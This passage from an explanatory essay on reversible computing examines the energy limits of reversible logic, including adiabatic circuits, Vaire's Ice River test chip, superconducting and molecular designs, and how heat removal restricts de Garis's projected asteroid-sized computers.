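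A Brownian machine needs a logically reversible program because it sometimes drifts backwards. In an ordinary program, several earlier states can lead to the same present state, so a machine drifting backwards may enter a state it was never in. These false states can vastly outnumber the real ones. To keep the machine from getting lost among them, the driving force has to supply roughly kT ln 2 of energy for each bit the program discards, which is again Landauer's bound.

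In a clocked machine, an outside mechanism drives all the parts through each step together, while they stay in contact with their warm surroundings. Bennett and Landauer imagined balls pushed slowly through pipes filled with a thick fluid. The friction is proportional to the speed, so halving the speed halves the heat produced in each step. The electronic version is the adiabatic circuit, which changes its voltages slowly to recover most of the stored energy.

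De Garis wanted atoms that flip every femtosecond and give off no heat. Brownian and clocked machines approach zero heat only as their speed approaches zero. In theory, ballistic machines can be fast and generate no heat, but only if they are isolated from thermal noise, and the atoms in a warm solid are in constant thermal motion. He was right that reversible logic need not generate heat, but no known type of machine would run without heat at the speed he assumed.

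### What neural networks erase

A neural network spends most of its computation on matrix multiplication. To get each output, it multiplies a list of inputs by a list of weights and adds up the products. On an ordinary chip this discards information in several places:

- A product doesn't determine the numbers that went into it. If two 4-bit numbers multiply to 0, they could be any of 31 pairs.
- The multiplier produces many intermediate bits and overwrites them in the next operation.
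- Floating-point addition rounds its result, so subtracting a number again may not restore the original total.
- Many networks then round the total to fewer bits or replace negative values with zero.

Addition doesn't have to discard information. Bennett gives the example of adding x to a stored number y, which a computer can undo by subtracting x as long as it still has x. Adding weight times input to a running total is reversible in the same way if the computer keeps the input and the weight, which it has to keep anyway, and uses whole numbers that never need rounding. A reversible multiplier would compute the product in blank memory, add it to the total, and then run the multiplication backward to clear that memory, which roughly doubles the work.

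Only the totals then need to be erased. Multiplying 10,000 inputs by a 10,000 x 10,000 matrix takes 10^8 multiplications but leaves only 10,000 totals. Erasing these totals, at 32 bits each, releases at least about 1 femtojoule, or about 130 femtojoules if the circuit dissipates 100 kT per erased bit. At the limit that Ho and colleagues estimated for conventional chips, the same matrix multiplication would use about 40 million femtojoules.

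The computer could also uncompute the totals. In a language model with 1,000 such matrices, or 10^11 weights, keeping every total until the model has produced one token (a word or part of a word) would take about 40 megabytes, compared with 50 gigabytes for the weights at 4 bits each. Attention, the step in which the model compares a token with earlier ones, would need more memory for long texts. Running the model backwards would then clear all the intermediate results but double the work again. By Thumann and Soloveichik's reasoning, this would rarely be worthwhile, because it replaces a few erasures that use little energy with a huge number of reversible operations.

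Each step of training changes all the weights, so reversing the whole chain of steps would require checkpoints of the entire model, with the extra memory and computation of the pebble game. But the computer could run the arithmetic within each step reversibly, then erase the old weights and the leftover totals. For the same model and a batch of a million tokens, these erasures would release at least about a millionth of a joule. At the conventional limit for 16-bit numbers, the arithmetic in that step would use about 2,000 joules. Neural networks therefore seem well suited to reversible computing, provided that engineers can build reversible multipliers that waste little energy.

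*Differentiable free energy surface* (2026), a machine learning paper on generative models, notes that adding extra variables can make any deterministic calculation reversible, and calls this "a theoretical route to energy-efficient computation".

Despite the name, reversible network architectures have a different purpose, which is to save memory during training. Training normally requires the computer to store every layer's results, because it needs them again to work out how to change the weights. A reversible architecture lets it recalculate them instead. One common design splits the data into two halves, A and B. A layer adds some function of B to A, then adds some function of the new A to B. To go back, the computer subtracts the same amounts in the opposite order, so the functions themselves don't have to be reversible.

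This saves memory, because the computer no longer has to store every layer's results, but it adds calculation. On an ordinary chip, each extra operation turns its switching energy into heat, so the method can increase energy use. Reversible hardware could run any network, including one whose layers discard information. Reversible layers would suit this hardware well, because each replaces its input with its output and leaves almost nothing to erase.

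## Reversible circuits that have been built or designed

A program that erases almost nothing saves energy only on a circuit that can recover the charge it uses. Engineers have built such circuits in silicon and in superconductors since the 1990s, and have designed others that have not been built. The best-known recent example, a silicon chip tested in 2025, saved 29 to 44% of its energy, far from the heat-free operation that de Garis assumed.

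### Charging a wire slowly

When an ordinary gate charges a wire of capacitance C to a voltage V, the supply delivers energy CV², and the resistance R of the path turns half of it into heat.

Adiabatic switching reduces this loss by raising the supply voltage gradually, so that the wire's voltage follows close behind. If the ramp lasts a time t, a steady current of about CV/t flows. A current I through a resistance R gives off heat at a rate of I²R, so the heat from the whole ramp is

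(CV/t)² × R × t = (RC/t)CV².

The formula holds when the ramp is much longer than RC, which is roughly the time the wire takes to respond to a sudden change. A ramp lasting 100 times RC loses 0.01CV², a fiftieth of the loss from a sudden step. Ramping the voltage back down returns the charge to the supply, with another small loss.

Halving a reversible circuit's speed halves its energy loss per operation. It also halves the number of operations per second, so power falls to a quarter. Two such circuits at half speed therefore perform as many operations per second as one at full speed, using half the power. Hannah Earley, a co-founder of the London company Vaire Computing, gave the same example in *Vaire Computing aims to tame the AI energy crisis* (von Hippel, 2025), but said that "energy" falls by a factor of four, which is true only of power. An ordinary chip gains much less from a slower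 clock, because its energy per operation doesn't fall unless its voltage does.

Slowing down an adiabatic circuit saves energy only up to a point, because transistors leak. Thornton divides the energy used by a real adiabatic circuit into three parts. The loss from ramping the voltage shrinks as the ramp gets longer, while the loss from leakage grows. The third part is fixed and arises partly because some transistors shut off before the wire reaches its full voltage.

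Ignoring the residue, the total loss is lowest when the ramp loss equals the leakage. Suppose a gate has a CV² of 0.1 femtojoules and an RC of one picosecond. With the older leakage of 10 nanoamperes per transistor, the best ramp lasts about 0.12 nanoseconds and cuts the loss roughly 30-fold. With the lower leakage that Ho and colleagues cite for newer transistors, the best ramp lasts about 28 nanoseconds and cuts the loss roughly 7,000-fold. A clock cycle has four steps of this length (a rise, a pause, a fall and another pause), so the second circuit would run at only about 9 megahertz, over 300 times slower than a present-day processor.

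*Quantum Foundations of Classical Reversible Computing* (2021) gives a general rule for energy loss in adiabatic technologies. At the speed that minimizes loss, the share of energy lost is proportional to the square root of the ratio between the time the circuit takes to settle and the time it can hold its state. Reducing leakage a hundredfold therefore reduces the minimum loss only tenfold.

### Why the logic has to be reversible

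To reset a wire with little heat, a circuit has to connect it to a supply that starts at the wire's own voltage. If the wire holds a 1, the supply has to start high and ramp down, and if it holds a 0, the supply has to start low. The circuit can connect the right supply only if some other signal, such as the inputs that produced the bit, still determines what the wire holds. Reversible logic keeps that signal. Without it, the circuit has to connect the wire to ground whatever its voltage, and the energy stored on a wire holding a 1 becomes heat.

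An adiabatic gate that erases a bit therefore loses a full switching energy, which Thornton puts at about a million times Landauer's bound of kT ln 2 in present CMOS. Reversibility thus starts to save energy in an adiabatic circuit while energy use is still far above the bound. This answers the common objection that real chips use too much energy for reversibility to matter.

Erasures also limit how much energy a partly reversible circuit can save. If one in every hundred switching events is an erasure, running the circuit more slowly can't reduce its energy use by more than a factor of about 100.

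Neural networks also look good by this test. At a million times the Landauer bound per bit, erasing the 10,000 totals from multiplying a vector by a 10,000 x 10,000 matrix would release about a million femtojoules. Nvidia's Rubin needs about 10 billion femtojoules for the same multiplication in 4-bit numbers, so energy use could fall by a factor of about 10,000 before these erasures became the limit.

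### The resonator

The ramped supply also times the circuit's operations, so engineers call it a power clock. It uses a resonator to collect the returning charge and deliver it again in the next cycle. In the simplest kind of resonator, energy moves back and forth between an inductor (a coil) and the circuit's capacitance, much as a pendulum's energy alternates between height and motion.

A resonator's quality factor, Q, is 2π times the energy it stores divided by the energy it loses per cycle. A resonator that loses half its energy each cycle has a Q of about 13, and one that loses 0.03% has a Q of about 21,000. Coils made from the metal wiring on a chip rarely have a Q much above 20, so a circuit can waste most of its energy in the coil even if its logic wastes almost none.

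The coil also has to handle a lot of power. DeBenedictis (2026), in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, points out that a reversible version of a chip needs about the same currents as the original because it has similar wires to charge. If a 700-watt processor were converted, hundreds of watts would still flow back and forth between its logic and its resonator, and only the power drawn from the outside supply would fall. He considers the inductor's Q the main reason earlier reversible chips never became products.

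The shape of the wave seems to be a smaller problem. A sine wave is easier to generate than ideal ramps with flat pauses between them. *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (2026) compares gates driven by a realistic oscillator with gates driven by ideal waveforms, and finds that the oscillator's sine wave doesn't significantly reduce efficiency.

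### Early test chips

In 1984 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, recommended using reversible logic to reduce the energy use of chips. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, later paid for a test chip. In 1993 Saed Younis and Thomas Knight at MIT described a logic family that used four clock phases and carried each signal on several wires. Sandia National Laboratories (2022) calls it the first fully adiabatic CMOS logic family that could be used to build any sequential circuit.

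MIT researchers, including Michael Frank, built working reversible chips later in the decade. Transistors were still getting cheaper and more efficient every two years, in line with Moore's law, so chip companies had little reason to adopt reversible designs. DeBenedictis counts about a dozen programmes that have made adiabatic CMOS test chips. Many of the chips worked as expected, but none led to anything complex enough to sell. Nearly all of them used coils outside the chip.

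Simulations have been more encouraging than products. Using a pessimistic model of 32-nanometre transistors, Hänninen, Snider and Lent (2014) estimated that slightly modified standard logic gates would reduce switching energy tenfold.

### Ice River

Vaire's test chip, Ice River, puts the resonator and the reversible logic on one piece of silicon. Frank, who joined the company in 2024 after years at Sandia, says it is the first chip to do so. An unnamed manufacturer made it in a 22-nanometre process. Earley told Clarke in *Vaire tips ‘reversible computing’ circuit that recycles 50% of energy* that her team had put most of its effort into the resonator and kept the logic simple and unoptimised. The logic consists of adders and shift registers, which pass bits along a row.

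The company and the press have given several figures for its energy savings, and these are easier to compare as recovery factors. Vaire's *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing* defines the recovery factor as the energy the logic uses in a cycle divided by the energy it turns into heat. An ordinary circuit has a factor of 1, and a factor of F means a saving of 1 − 1/F.

| Figure | What it describes | Recovery factor | Energy saved |
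|---|---|---|---|
| "50%" or "half" | The resonator, in simulation | 2 | 50% |
| 1.77 | An array of capacitors on the chip | 1.77 | 44% |
| 1.41, or "around 30%" | An adder on the chip | 1.41 | 29% |

Kahn (2025), in *Startup working on ‘reversible computing’ chip for AI*, reported in May 2025 that the first figure, one half, was a simulation result for the resonator and that the finished chips were still on their way from the factory. Some coverage did not distinguish between the simulation and a finished chip. For example, BeBeez's *Vaire Computing tapes out demo chip* (2025) described a chip already built with a resonator that could recycle half its energy.

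The company tested the chip in August. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reported a saving of about 30%, which matches the result for the adder. The two recovery factors come from Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, which rewrites a report from the trade publication EE Times. The Quantum Zeitgeist article dates the announcement to March 2025, which can't be right if the chips were still in transit in May. But its recovery factors fit the other reports, since both are below the simulated value of 2 and the adder, which performs logic, did worse than plain capacitors.

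The baseline is less clear. Science News describes it as a regular chip performing the same computation, and Quantum Zeitgeist as a conventional square-wave driver. The difference matters because a wire in an ordinary chip uses energy only when its value changes, while an adiabatic circuit charges every node in every cycle, as Thornton notes. If values change in one cycle out of ten, an adiabatic circuit has to recover about 95% of its energy to match an ordinary chip. But any recovery counts as a saving when the baseline is a square wave that charges and discharges the circuit every cycle.

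A saving of 30% is also possible without reversible logic. *Resonant Energy Recycling SRAM Architecture* (2020) describes a 28-nanometre test chip with coils built into its memory, which used 20 to 30% less power than the same amount of conventional memory at clock rates up to one gigahertz. The extra switching transistors added only 2% to the area. Ice River is good evidence that an on-chip resonator can drive reversible logic at 500 megahertz, but its saving is therefore too small to show that the reversible logic caused it.

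All the measurements come from Vaire. In May 2025 test kits were on their way to academic laboratories and potential customers, and Kahn noted that nobody outside the company had verified its results. The outside engineers in the Science News article were enthusiastic but reported no tests of their own. One of them, DeBenedictis, who runs a small company in the same field called Zettaflops, said Vaire was closer to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it.

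Vaire planned to put more effort into the logic of its second chip, aiming for competitive performance, power and area. Von Hippel reported a target of 2027 or 2028 for a commercially competitive product. In April 2026, Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* still described the company's silicon as a proof of concept. For 2026, Vaire's website lists press coverage and an award for Earley, but no measurements from a new chip.

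### Superconducting logic

Superconducting circuits lose far less energy than silicon ones. The leading adiabatic type, the adiabatic quantum-flux-parametron (AQFP), is a small superconducting loop with two Josephson junctions, which are thin barriers that a current can cross without resistance. The direction of the current around the loop represents 0 or 1. A slowly rising control current turns a single energy valley into two, and a weak input signal determines which one the loop settles into. The loop releases little heat because its state moves into that valley gradually instead of dropping suddenly.

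In 2019, researchers at Yokohama National University reported a loss of about 24 kT per junction in an 8-bit adder at about 4 kelvin. At that temperature, 24 kT is 1.3 x 10^-21 joules, less than half the room-temperature Landauer bound. But removing the heat takes work, and even a perfect refrigerator would raise the total to 24 kT at room temperature, or 10^-19 joules. *Classical Reversible Computation by Quantum Coherence* (Loss, 2026) uses a more realistic efficiency, at which removing one joule of heat at 4 kelvin takes about 330 joules of work, which raises the total to 4.4 x 10^-19 joules per junction.

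A basic AQFP gate has six junctions and outputs the majority value of its three inputs. It would use about 2.6 x 10^-18 joules including cooling, about 40 times less than 0.1 femtojoules, the low end of the range that Ho and colleagues give for switching an ordinary gate. Thornton also found that AQFP has better open-source design tools than any other adiabatic technology.

The biggest weakness of superconducting circuits is their size. In one layer of a commercial superconducting process that DeBenedictis describes, wires must be at least 0.8 micrometres wide with gaps of at least one micrometre, so their centres are at least 1.8 micrometres apart. The gates on a "2 nm" silicon chip are about 48 nanometres apart, nearly 40 times closer. A superconducting computer would also need either a lot of memory that works in the cold or a constant flow of data to and from warm memory.

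### Device proposals from 2026

DeBenedictis proposes using superconductors only for the coil. Normal inductors store energy in a magnetic field that spreads into the space around them. Kinetic inductors store energy in the motion of charge carriers inside a thin superconducting film, so they can be much smaller and designers can pack them close together. The films he considers can hold about 2.7 x 10^-17 joules per square micrometre.

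His first example is Horse Ridge, Intel's chip for controlling quantum computers, which measures 4 by 4 millimetres and gives off 10 to 165 milliwatts of heat at 4 kelvin. A film of the same area could store 4.3 x 10^-10 joules and deliver that energy a billion times a second, which comes to about 425 milliwatts, more than the chip needs. The application makes sense because a quantum computer needs a refrigerator anyway, and each watt saved inside it saves hundreds of watts outside.

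DeBenedictis also calculates that a 14-watt room-temperature chip could be converted to a reversible chip of about one square centimetre, running at 4 kelvin and at 0.4 volts instead of 1. To use less power than the original once refrigeration is counted, the reversible chip would have to lose less than about 40 milliwatts as heat. AI processors would be much harder to convert. Nvidia's B200 would need hundreds of layers of film, which DeBenedictis suggests making with methods from stacked flash memory. His paper presents a planning method with worked examples, and he has not built the circuit.

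Loss, a physicist who works on quantum computing with spins, proposes storing each bit in the spin of a single charge carrier in germanium. Electric fields hold the carrier in a tiny region called a quantum dot. Three spins in a row form a Toffoli gate, with the target in the middle. Voltage pulses make the target carrier hop back and forth between two dots, where its spin turns about different axes. The outer spins change how fast it turns, and the hops are timed to flip it only when both outer spins point down. The gate does ordinary computing on quantum hardware, since its bits begin and end as 0s and 1s.

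In Loss's simulations, a gate takes 172 nanoseconds, is wrong up to 0.53% of the time and uses 4.8 x 10^-21 joules, or about 125 times kT ln 2 at 4 kelvin. Including the energy for cooling, that is about 100 times less than his estimate for an efficient CMOS version. He expects improved devices to use less than kT ln 2 per gate, which would increase the advantage over CMOS to about 30,000 times.

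Error correction would use up much of this gain. Loss gives the example of repeated three-way majority votes, which at four levels require 81 copies of everything. With the present parameters, the 81 copies would use about as much energy as the CMOS gate, but with the improved devices they would still use several hundred times less. His estimate also assumes that the pulse generator recovers its own energy and that millions of gates share each generator. Experimenters have moved spins between dots with very few errors, but nobody has built this gate.

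The momentum-driven gate of Tang and colleagues also exists only in simulation. Its loops are like those in AQFP and respond within a few picoseconds. The slower method they compare it with used 53.6 kT on average, mostly because for one of the four input combinations the circuit has to drop into a lower energy valley and give up its energy as heat.

### Mechanical logic made of molecules

In *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler proposed the design closest to de Garis's machine. In his "rod logic", stiff carbon rods a few atoms thick slide in a solid frame. Each rod has knobs, and its position determines whether they block a rod that crosses it. The machine computes by sliding rods forward, and it can undo the steps by sliding them back in reverse order. Ralph Merkle and colleagues have since designed a version that replaces the sliding parts with rigid bars and rotating joints.

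Drexler estimated that a gate could occupy 10 cubic nanometres, switch in about 0.1 nanoseconds and dissipate less than 10^-21 joules, below the Landauer bound. Ten cubic nanometres of diamond contains fewer than 2,000 atoms, so 10^24 atoms would make about 6 x 10^20 gates. At full speed they would give off roughly six billion watts.

Slowing the machine down would greatly reduce its heat output, because friction, like electrical resistance losses, falls at lower speeds. If the heat per operation kept falling in proportion to the speed, running each gate about 7,500 times slower would cut the total to 100 watts. The machine would still perform almost 10^27 operations a second, nearly 11 orders of magnitude above de Garis's figure for the brain and about 13 below his figure for the hand-held machine.

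These numbers depend on calculated friction in parts that nobody can make yet, because chemists can't place atoms accurately enough to build even one working gate of this kind. Some energy losses also may not shrink as the parts move more slowly. Still, the calculation suggests that a large reversible computer might work best with a huge number of slow elements rather than atoms that flip every femtosecond.

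### The 4,000-fold projection

Vaire aims eventually to approach 4,000 times the energy efficiency of present chips, according to eeNews Europe's *Vaire co-founders discuss adiabatic reversible computing*. Earley has given a timescale of 10 to 15 years. The 4,000 figure comes from an analysis by Frank. Someone involved in that work, replying to colanderman on Hacker News, explains that the figure includes some gains from smaller transistors, that detailed circuit simulations gave savings of about the same size, and that the resonator's Q limits what is achievable in practice.

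Boing Boing's *Breakthrough in reversible computing technology* (2025), citing IEEE Spectrum, reports that Vaire expects its planned resonator, a tiny vibrating mechanical device that replaces the coil, to recover 99.97% of the energy. That is a recovery factor of about 3,300, compared with 1.41 for the adder on Ice River. The logic would also have to lose this little energy, which by the estimate above would require very low leakage and a clock rate of around ten megahertz.

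A 4,000-fold gain would raise Rubin's 4-bit efficiency to about 7 x 10^16 operations per joule, roughly 15 times the limit that Ho and colleagues estimate for conventional chips. That would still be far too little for de Garis's projection. The planned resonator would lose three parts in 10,000 of its energy per cycle, but an Avogadro machine running on 100 watts could lose only six parts in 10^19 per flip.

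AI may be the best application for slow, efficient chips, because a neural network's arithmetic divides easily among many processors. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that using more reversible chips at lower speed saves energy overall, and that cooler chips could sit closer together, shortening the distance data travels. Rodolfo Rosini, Vaire's chief executive, told Kahn that the company's main innovation was to target parallel processors, while earlier projects had tried to compete with fast general-purpose ones.

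### Obstacles to a commercial chip

If chips run slower, a data centre has to buy more of them to do the same work. An H100 running at 700 watts for five years uses about $3,000 of electricity at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, but it sold for roughly $25,000 or more when new. Buying a second chip and running both at half speed would save only about half the electricity bill. At those prices, reversible computing isn't worth the money unless the chips become much cheaper or power is so scarce that a data centre can't get more at any reasonable price. Rosini is counting on scarcity, and says in The Entrepreneurs Network's *Cool Runnings* that the world is running out of power for computing.

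Reversible circuits also take up more silicon. Most adiabatic families carry every signal on a pair of wires, one high when the other is low, which roughly doubles the number of transistors. Storing and uncomputing intermediate results adds more, and the resonator also takes up space. Vaire acknowledges "slightly more silicon area" and lower maximum clock rates in its paper. Thornton doubts that the approach will suit general-purpose processors. He expects it to work best for repetitive arithmetic that keeps the hardware busy, with conventional logic controlling it.

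Designers have few tools for reversible circuits. A 2019 survey that Thornton quotes found that engineers laid out most adiabatic circuits by hand, and Vaire's team designed Ice River partly by hand. Ordinary tools can also optimise for the wrong thing. In the circuits Thornton considers, energy depends mainly on how many transistors each signal controls, so a version with more gates can use less energy. His program, RENESIS, converts an ordinary design into a reversible adiabatic one and minimises this quantity. On 15 of 19 circuits he held out for testing, its optional extra steps improved on the default result, and the median energy fell to 91% of the default. These figures are calculated and leave out the power clock.

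Rosini told Kahn that none of the leading chip companies he approached was actively working on reversible computing, and that the only one that had considered it had made it a low priority. Vaire tries to make adoption easier by using existing factories and hiding the reversible logic inside the chip, so that customers can keep their software. It had raised about $10 million by May 2025, a small sum for a chip company. It hopes to license its resonator to other designers as well as sell its own chips.

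Most of the optimistic forecasts come from people with a stake in the outcome. Earley, Frank and Rosini work for Vaire, and DeBenedictis's company would benefit if kinetic inductors caught on. But DeBenedictis is also critical of the field's record, which he compares to an infinite loop in which each new team hears the standard objections about leakage, area, speed and tools, persuades its funders that the risks are acceptable, and then builds another small chip that reaches the same milestone as the last. He argues that the field needs a test chip designed from the start to scale up, rather than another demonstration of energy recovery.

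## How heat removal and signal delay limit a large computer

De Garis's claim that a reversible computer can grow to any size depends on the computer giving off no heat. Even a little heat matters in a large machine, because the parts fill its volume while the heat has to leave through its surface. Doubling the radius of a spherical computer gives it eight times as many parts but only four times as much surface.

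### How speed grows with size

Because of the Landauer bound, an irreversible computer's maximum speed is proportional to how fast it can remove heat, and so to its surface area, which grows as r² for a sphere of radius r. Once heat is the limit, extra volume can add memory but no speed.

A reversible computer can give off less heat per operation by running more slowly. Suppose it has N elements that each flip f times a second, and each flip loses an energy cf, where c is a constant. Each element then gives off cf² of power, so the machine gives off P = Ncf². For a fixed P, each element can flip √(P/(Nc)) times a second, and the total rate is √(PN/c) flips a second.

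The heat a computer can remove per second, P, is proportional to its surface area A, and its number of elements, N, is proportional to its volume V. A reversible computer's total rate is therefore proportional to √(AV), or r^(5/2) for a sphere of radius r, and the rate of each element is proportional to r^(-1/2). If the radius quadruples, a reversible computer becomes 32 times as fast overall, though each element runs at half the speed. An irreversible computer becomes 16 times as fast overall.

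Michael Frank found this scaling for adiabatic machines in his 1999 thesis. Earley argued in *A Universal Constraint on Computational Rates in Physical Systems* (2022) that no computer in contact with warm surroundings can scale better. Her result favours reversible computers, which her company Vaire designs, over conventional ones, but it contradicts the idea that reversible computers could run at any speed without producing heat.

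### Earley's argument

The proof has six main steps:

1. Divide the world into a computer that engineers control and an environment that they don't. The environment quickly scrambles any trace of its contact with the computer, so nobody can use those traces to undo errors.
2. Thermal motion sometimes knocks the computer into a wrong state. It has to correct these errors regularly and pass their entropy to the environment.
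3. If the computer has m independent digital parts, the chance of an error grows in proportion to m. An error could leave the computer in any of its possible states, so the entropy of each error also grows in proportion to m. Together these make entropy production grow as m².
4. The Margolus-Levitin limit makes the maximum computing rate proportional to m, for a given energy per part. Entropy production therefore grows at least as the square of the computing rate.
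5. Dividing the computer into separately corrected units spreads the load. With the best division of speed among them, the minimum heat is proportional to the square of the total rate divided by the machine's total energy, including its mass.
6. The total energy is proportional to volume, and heat removal is proportional to the area of the smallest convex surface around the machine. This gives √(AV).

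Step 5 covers weak and strong thermal contact. If contact is weak, the chance of an error grows with the square of the time since the last check, so frequent checks suppress errors (the quantum Zeno effect). If contact is strong, frequent checks don't help, and the fastest design has as many small independent units as possible. Earley thinks strong contact will probably always matter in a large machine, because avoiding this would require checking the entire machine in one operation or isolating its parts from each other's heat.

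Many designs would fall short of this upper bound. In the earlier paper *Engines of Parsimony*, Earley (2020) found that a fast ballistic machine without such frequent checks does no better than an irreversible one, but that a Brownian machine made of molecules could reach √(AV). In the Brownian machine, a slight excess of "forward" fuel molecules over "backward" ones pushes the computation along. The net speed is proportional to this excess, called the bias, and the heat is proportional to its square when the bias is small.

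Her example is a sphere one metre in radius that gives off 500 watts per square metre. It contains particles 10 nanometres wide, each attempting one step a second. The cooling would allow a bias of about 0.4, meaning seven steps forwards for every three back. At that bias each net step releases about 0.85 kT, slightly more than the minimum for erasing a bit. Reversibility therefore saves no energy at this size and speed, and would do so only in a larger machine or one with faster particles.

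Levitin and Toffoli, in *Thermodynamic cost of reversible computing*, had reached a different conclusion. Their formula for the power a reversible machine gives off is

P = εhR²/((1 − ε)N),

where ε is the probability of an error at each step, h is Planck's constant, R is the computing rate and N is here the number of energy levels the machine uses. The heat seems to grow as R². But they assume that the machine runs at its maximum speed, which is proportional to N, and that ε stays the same. The heat is then simply proportional to R, and the total rate can grow only as fast as the surface area. Earley instead calculates how the probability of an error changes with the machine's speed and design.

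A machine thermally isolated from its surroundings might avoid this limit. Earley cites work by Pidaparthi and Lent in which the energy lost in such a system falls exponentially as switching slows, much faster than in an ordinary adiabatic circuit. When they added thermal contact, the ordinary adiabatic behaviour returned.

### An asteroid-sized computer

We can apply the bound to de Garis's asteroid, which he expected to make 10^52 flips a second. A solid sphere with a radius of 500 metres and 5 x 10^28 atoms per cubic metre, about the density of silicon, has 2.6 x 10^37 atoms. If every atom flips once a femtosecond, the sphere makes 2.6 times as many flips a second as he expected.

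Suppose the sphere runs at 300 K and its cooling removes one megawatt per square metre, or 3.1 x 10^12 watts in total. Suppose also that a one-femtosecond flip loses kT ln 2 of energy, and that the loss is inversely proportional to the flip's duration. The kT ln 2 figure is generous to de Garis, since flips that fast would probably lose much more.

If every flip erased a bit, the machine could make 1.1 x 10^33 flips a second. A reversible machine could make 5.4 x 10^42, five billion times as many, with each atom flipping about once every 5 microseconds. That is still two billion times fewer than de Garis projected, and it would shrink the machine's projected lead over the brain from 36 orders of magnitude to about 27.

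The table changes one assumption at a time:

| Change | Irreversible flips per second | Reversible flips per second | Time between an atom's flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 x 10^33 | 5.4 x 10^42 | 4.9 microseconds |
| Cooling of 100 MW per m² | 1.1 x 10^35 | 5.4 x 10^43 | 0.49 microseconds |
| Cooling only by radiation at 300 K | 5.0 x 10^29 | 1.1 x 10^41 | 230 microseconds |
| Loss of 40 kT per erasure or femtosecond flip | 1.9 x 10^31 | 7.0 x 10^41 | 37 microseconds |
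| Reversible loss a million times lower | 1.1 x 10^33 | 5.4 x 10^45 | 4.9 nanoseconds |
| Radius of 50 km | 1.1 x 10^37 | 5.4 x 10^47 | 49 microseconds |

Because of the square root, even large improvements have modest effects. To reach 10^52 flips a second at the original size, engineers would have to reduce the loss by a factor of more than 10^18. Otherwise they would need a sphere about 2,600 kilometres in radius, slightly larger than Mercury.

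If Drexler's rod-logic gates filled the sphere, and their friction kept falling in proportion to their speed, the sphere could perform about 10^39 gate operations a second.

De Garis's machine needs femtosecond flips and almost no heat, but it can't have both at this density. If the whole sphere flipped every femtosecond, the assumed loss would produce 7.5 x 10^31 watts of heat, about 200,000 times the Sun's output. Making the machine smaller doesn't solve the problem, because even a single layer of atoms would give off 4 x 10^13 watts per square metre, 40 million times what the cooling could remove.

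The same conflict applies to his hand-held machine. At 100 watts, its 10^24 atoms could each flip about once every 0.17 microseconds, for a total of 6 x 10^30 flips a second. This is still almost 15 orders of magnitude above his figure for the brain.

### Getting heat out and power in

The estimate assumes that heat from the centre of the sphere can reach the surface. A solid sphere couldn't conduct it that far. Even if the sphere were diamond, which conducts heat about five times as well as copper, the centre would have to be about 125,000 degrees hotter than the surface. The machine would therefore need coolant channels throughout its volume. Water that warmed by 50 degrees would have to flow through them at about 15,000 cubic metres a second, close to the average flow of the Mississippi. The channels would take space from the computing hardware, and pumping the water would generate more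 heat.

Without coolant, size would limit a computer even more strictly. For a fixed temperature difference between centre and surface, the heat that a solid sphere of radius r can conduct away grows only in proportion to r. The rate of reversible computing would then grow as r² and the rate of irreversible computing as r.

In space, the heat must ultimately leave as radiation. A surface at 300 K radiates about 460 watts per square metre, so 3.1 x 10^12 watts would need 6,800 square kilometres of radiator. Sandberg points out that a sphere is the worst shape for this and suggests pumping coolant out to large radiators. Earley's convex surface limits how much folding a surface into fins can help, because all the heat still has to pass through the space around the fins. Radiators that extend far from the machine avoid this limit, but their coolant still has to carry the heat out through the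 surface of the core.

The sphere must take in power at the same rate as it removes heat. Its 3.1 terawatts is nearly as much as all the world's power stations generate. If the sphere were near the Earth and ran only on the sunlight that fell on it, about 1,000 watts per square metre, it would receive 0.8 gigawatts and make about 8 x 10^40 flips a second.

The energy stored inside is far larger. At 40 kT per atom, the sphere would hold 4 x 10^18 joules, equivalent to about 1,000 megatons of TNT. At one flip every 5 microseconds, it could lose only about 3.5 parts in 10^12 of that energy per flip.

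### Stacked chips

Today's AI chips give off close to one megawatt of heat per square metre of processor silicon. An H100 gives off 0.86 megawatts per square metre. Nvidia's Rubin, which has two processor chips near the maximum printable size, gives off about 1.0 to 1.3 megawatts per square metre, based on power estimates for 2026. These figures are slightly too high for the processors alone because they include heat from memory.

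Stacking two such processors would double the heat under the same area of cooler. A conventional stack already at its cooling limit gains no speed from extra layers, except where shorter wires save energy. The total speed of a reversible stack could grow with the square root of the number of layers, as in the asteroid example. If leakage stayed small, 100 layers each running at a tenth of full speed would do ten times the work of a single layer at full speed and give off the same heat.

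The layers also block each other's heat. Suppose the wiring and bonding in each layer resist heat flow as much as 10 micrometres of glass. If 100 layers produce equal amounts of heat and a cooler on top removes a total of one megawatt per square metre, the bottom layer would be about 500 degrees hotter than the top. A tall stack would have to use much less power or have coolant flowing between its layers. De Garis's hundred million layers would face the same problem on a far larger scale.

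### Errors

Correcting a random error releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, as Lloyd notes, even in a computer that is otherwise reversible. The 500-metre sphere's cooling could remove the heat from 1.1 x 10^33 corrections a second, or one per atom every 6.6 hours. Correcting errors more frequent than that would leave no cooling for computing.

At one flip every 5 microseconds, this allows one error in about five billion flips. A barrier of 40 kT should keep thermal errors well below that rate, but other designs would make too many errors. The spin gate that Loss simulated has an error rate of up to 0.53%, which would limit the sphere to about 2 x 10^35 flips a second, even if each correction released only the minimum heat.

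Earley distinguishes external errors, such as those from cosmic rays, from errors that arise inside the computer. External disturbances enter through the surface, so as the machine gets larger they grow no faster than its ability to remove heat. Radioactive decay and thermal damage happen throughout the volume, and their rate doesn't fall when the computer slows down. Beyond some size, the energy needed to correct the resulting errors removes the advantage of reversibility.

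Sandberg calculated how large a machine could be if it used energy only to correct errors. In one example, the machine stores 10^18 bits per cubic metre, and each bit suffers a non-thermal error about once every 12 days. His formula allows a radius of more than 10^12 metres, larger than that of Jupiter's orbit. With one bit per atom and the same error rate, radiation at 300 K would limit the radius to about 10 metres. A large machine with such dense memory would therefore need much more reliable bits.

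### Signal delay

Light takes 3.3 microseconds to cross the one-kilometre sphere. An atom that flipped every femtosecond would flip 3.3 billion times in that time, but at the rate that cooling allows, it would flip less than once.

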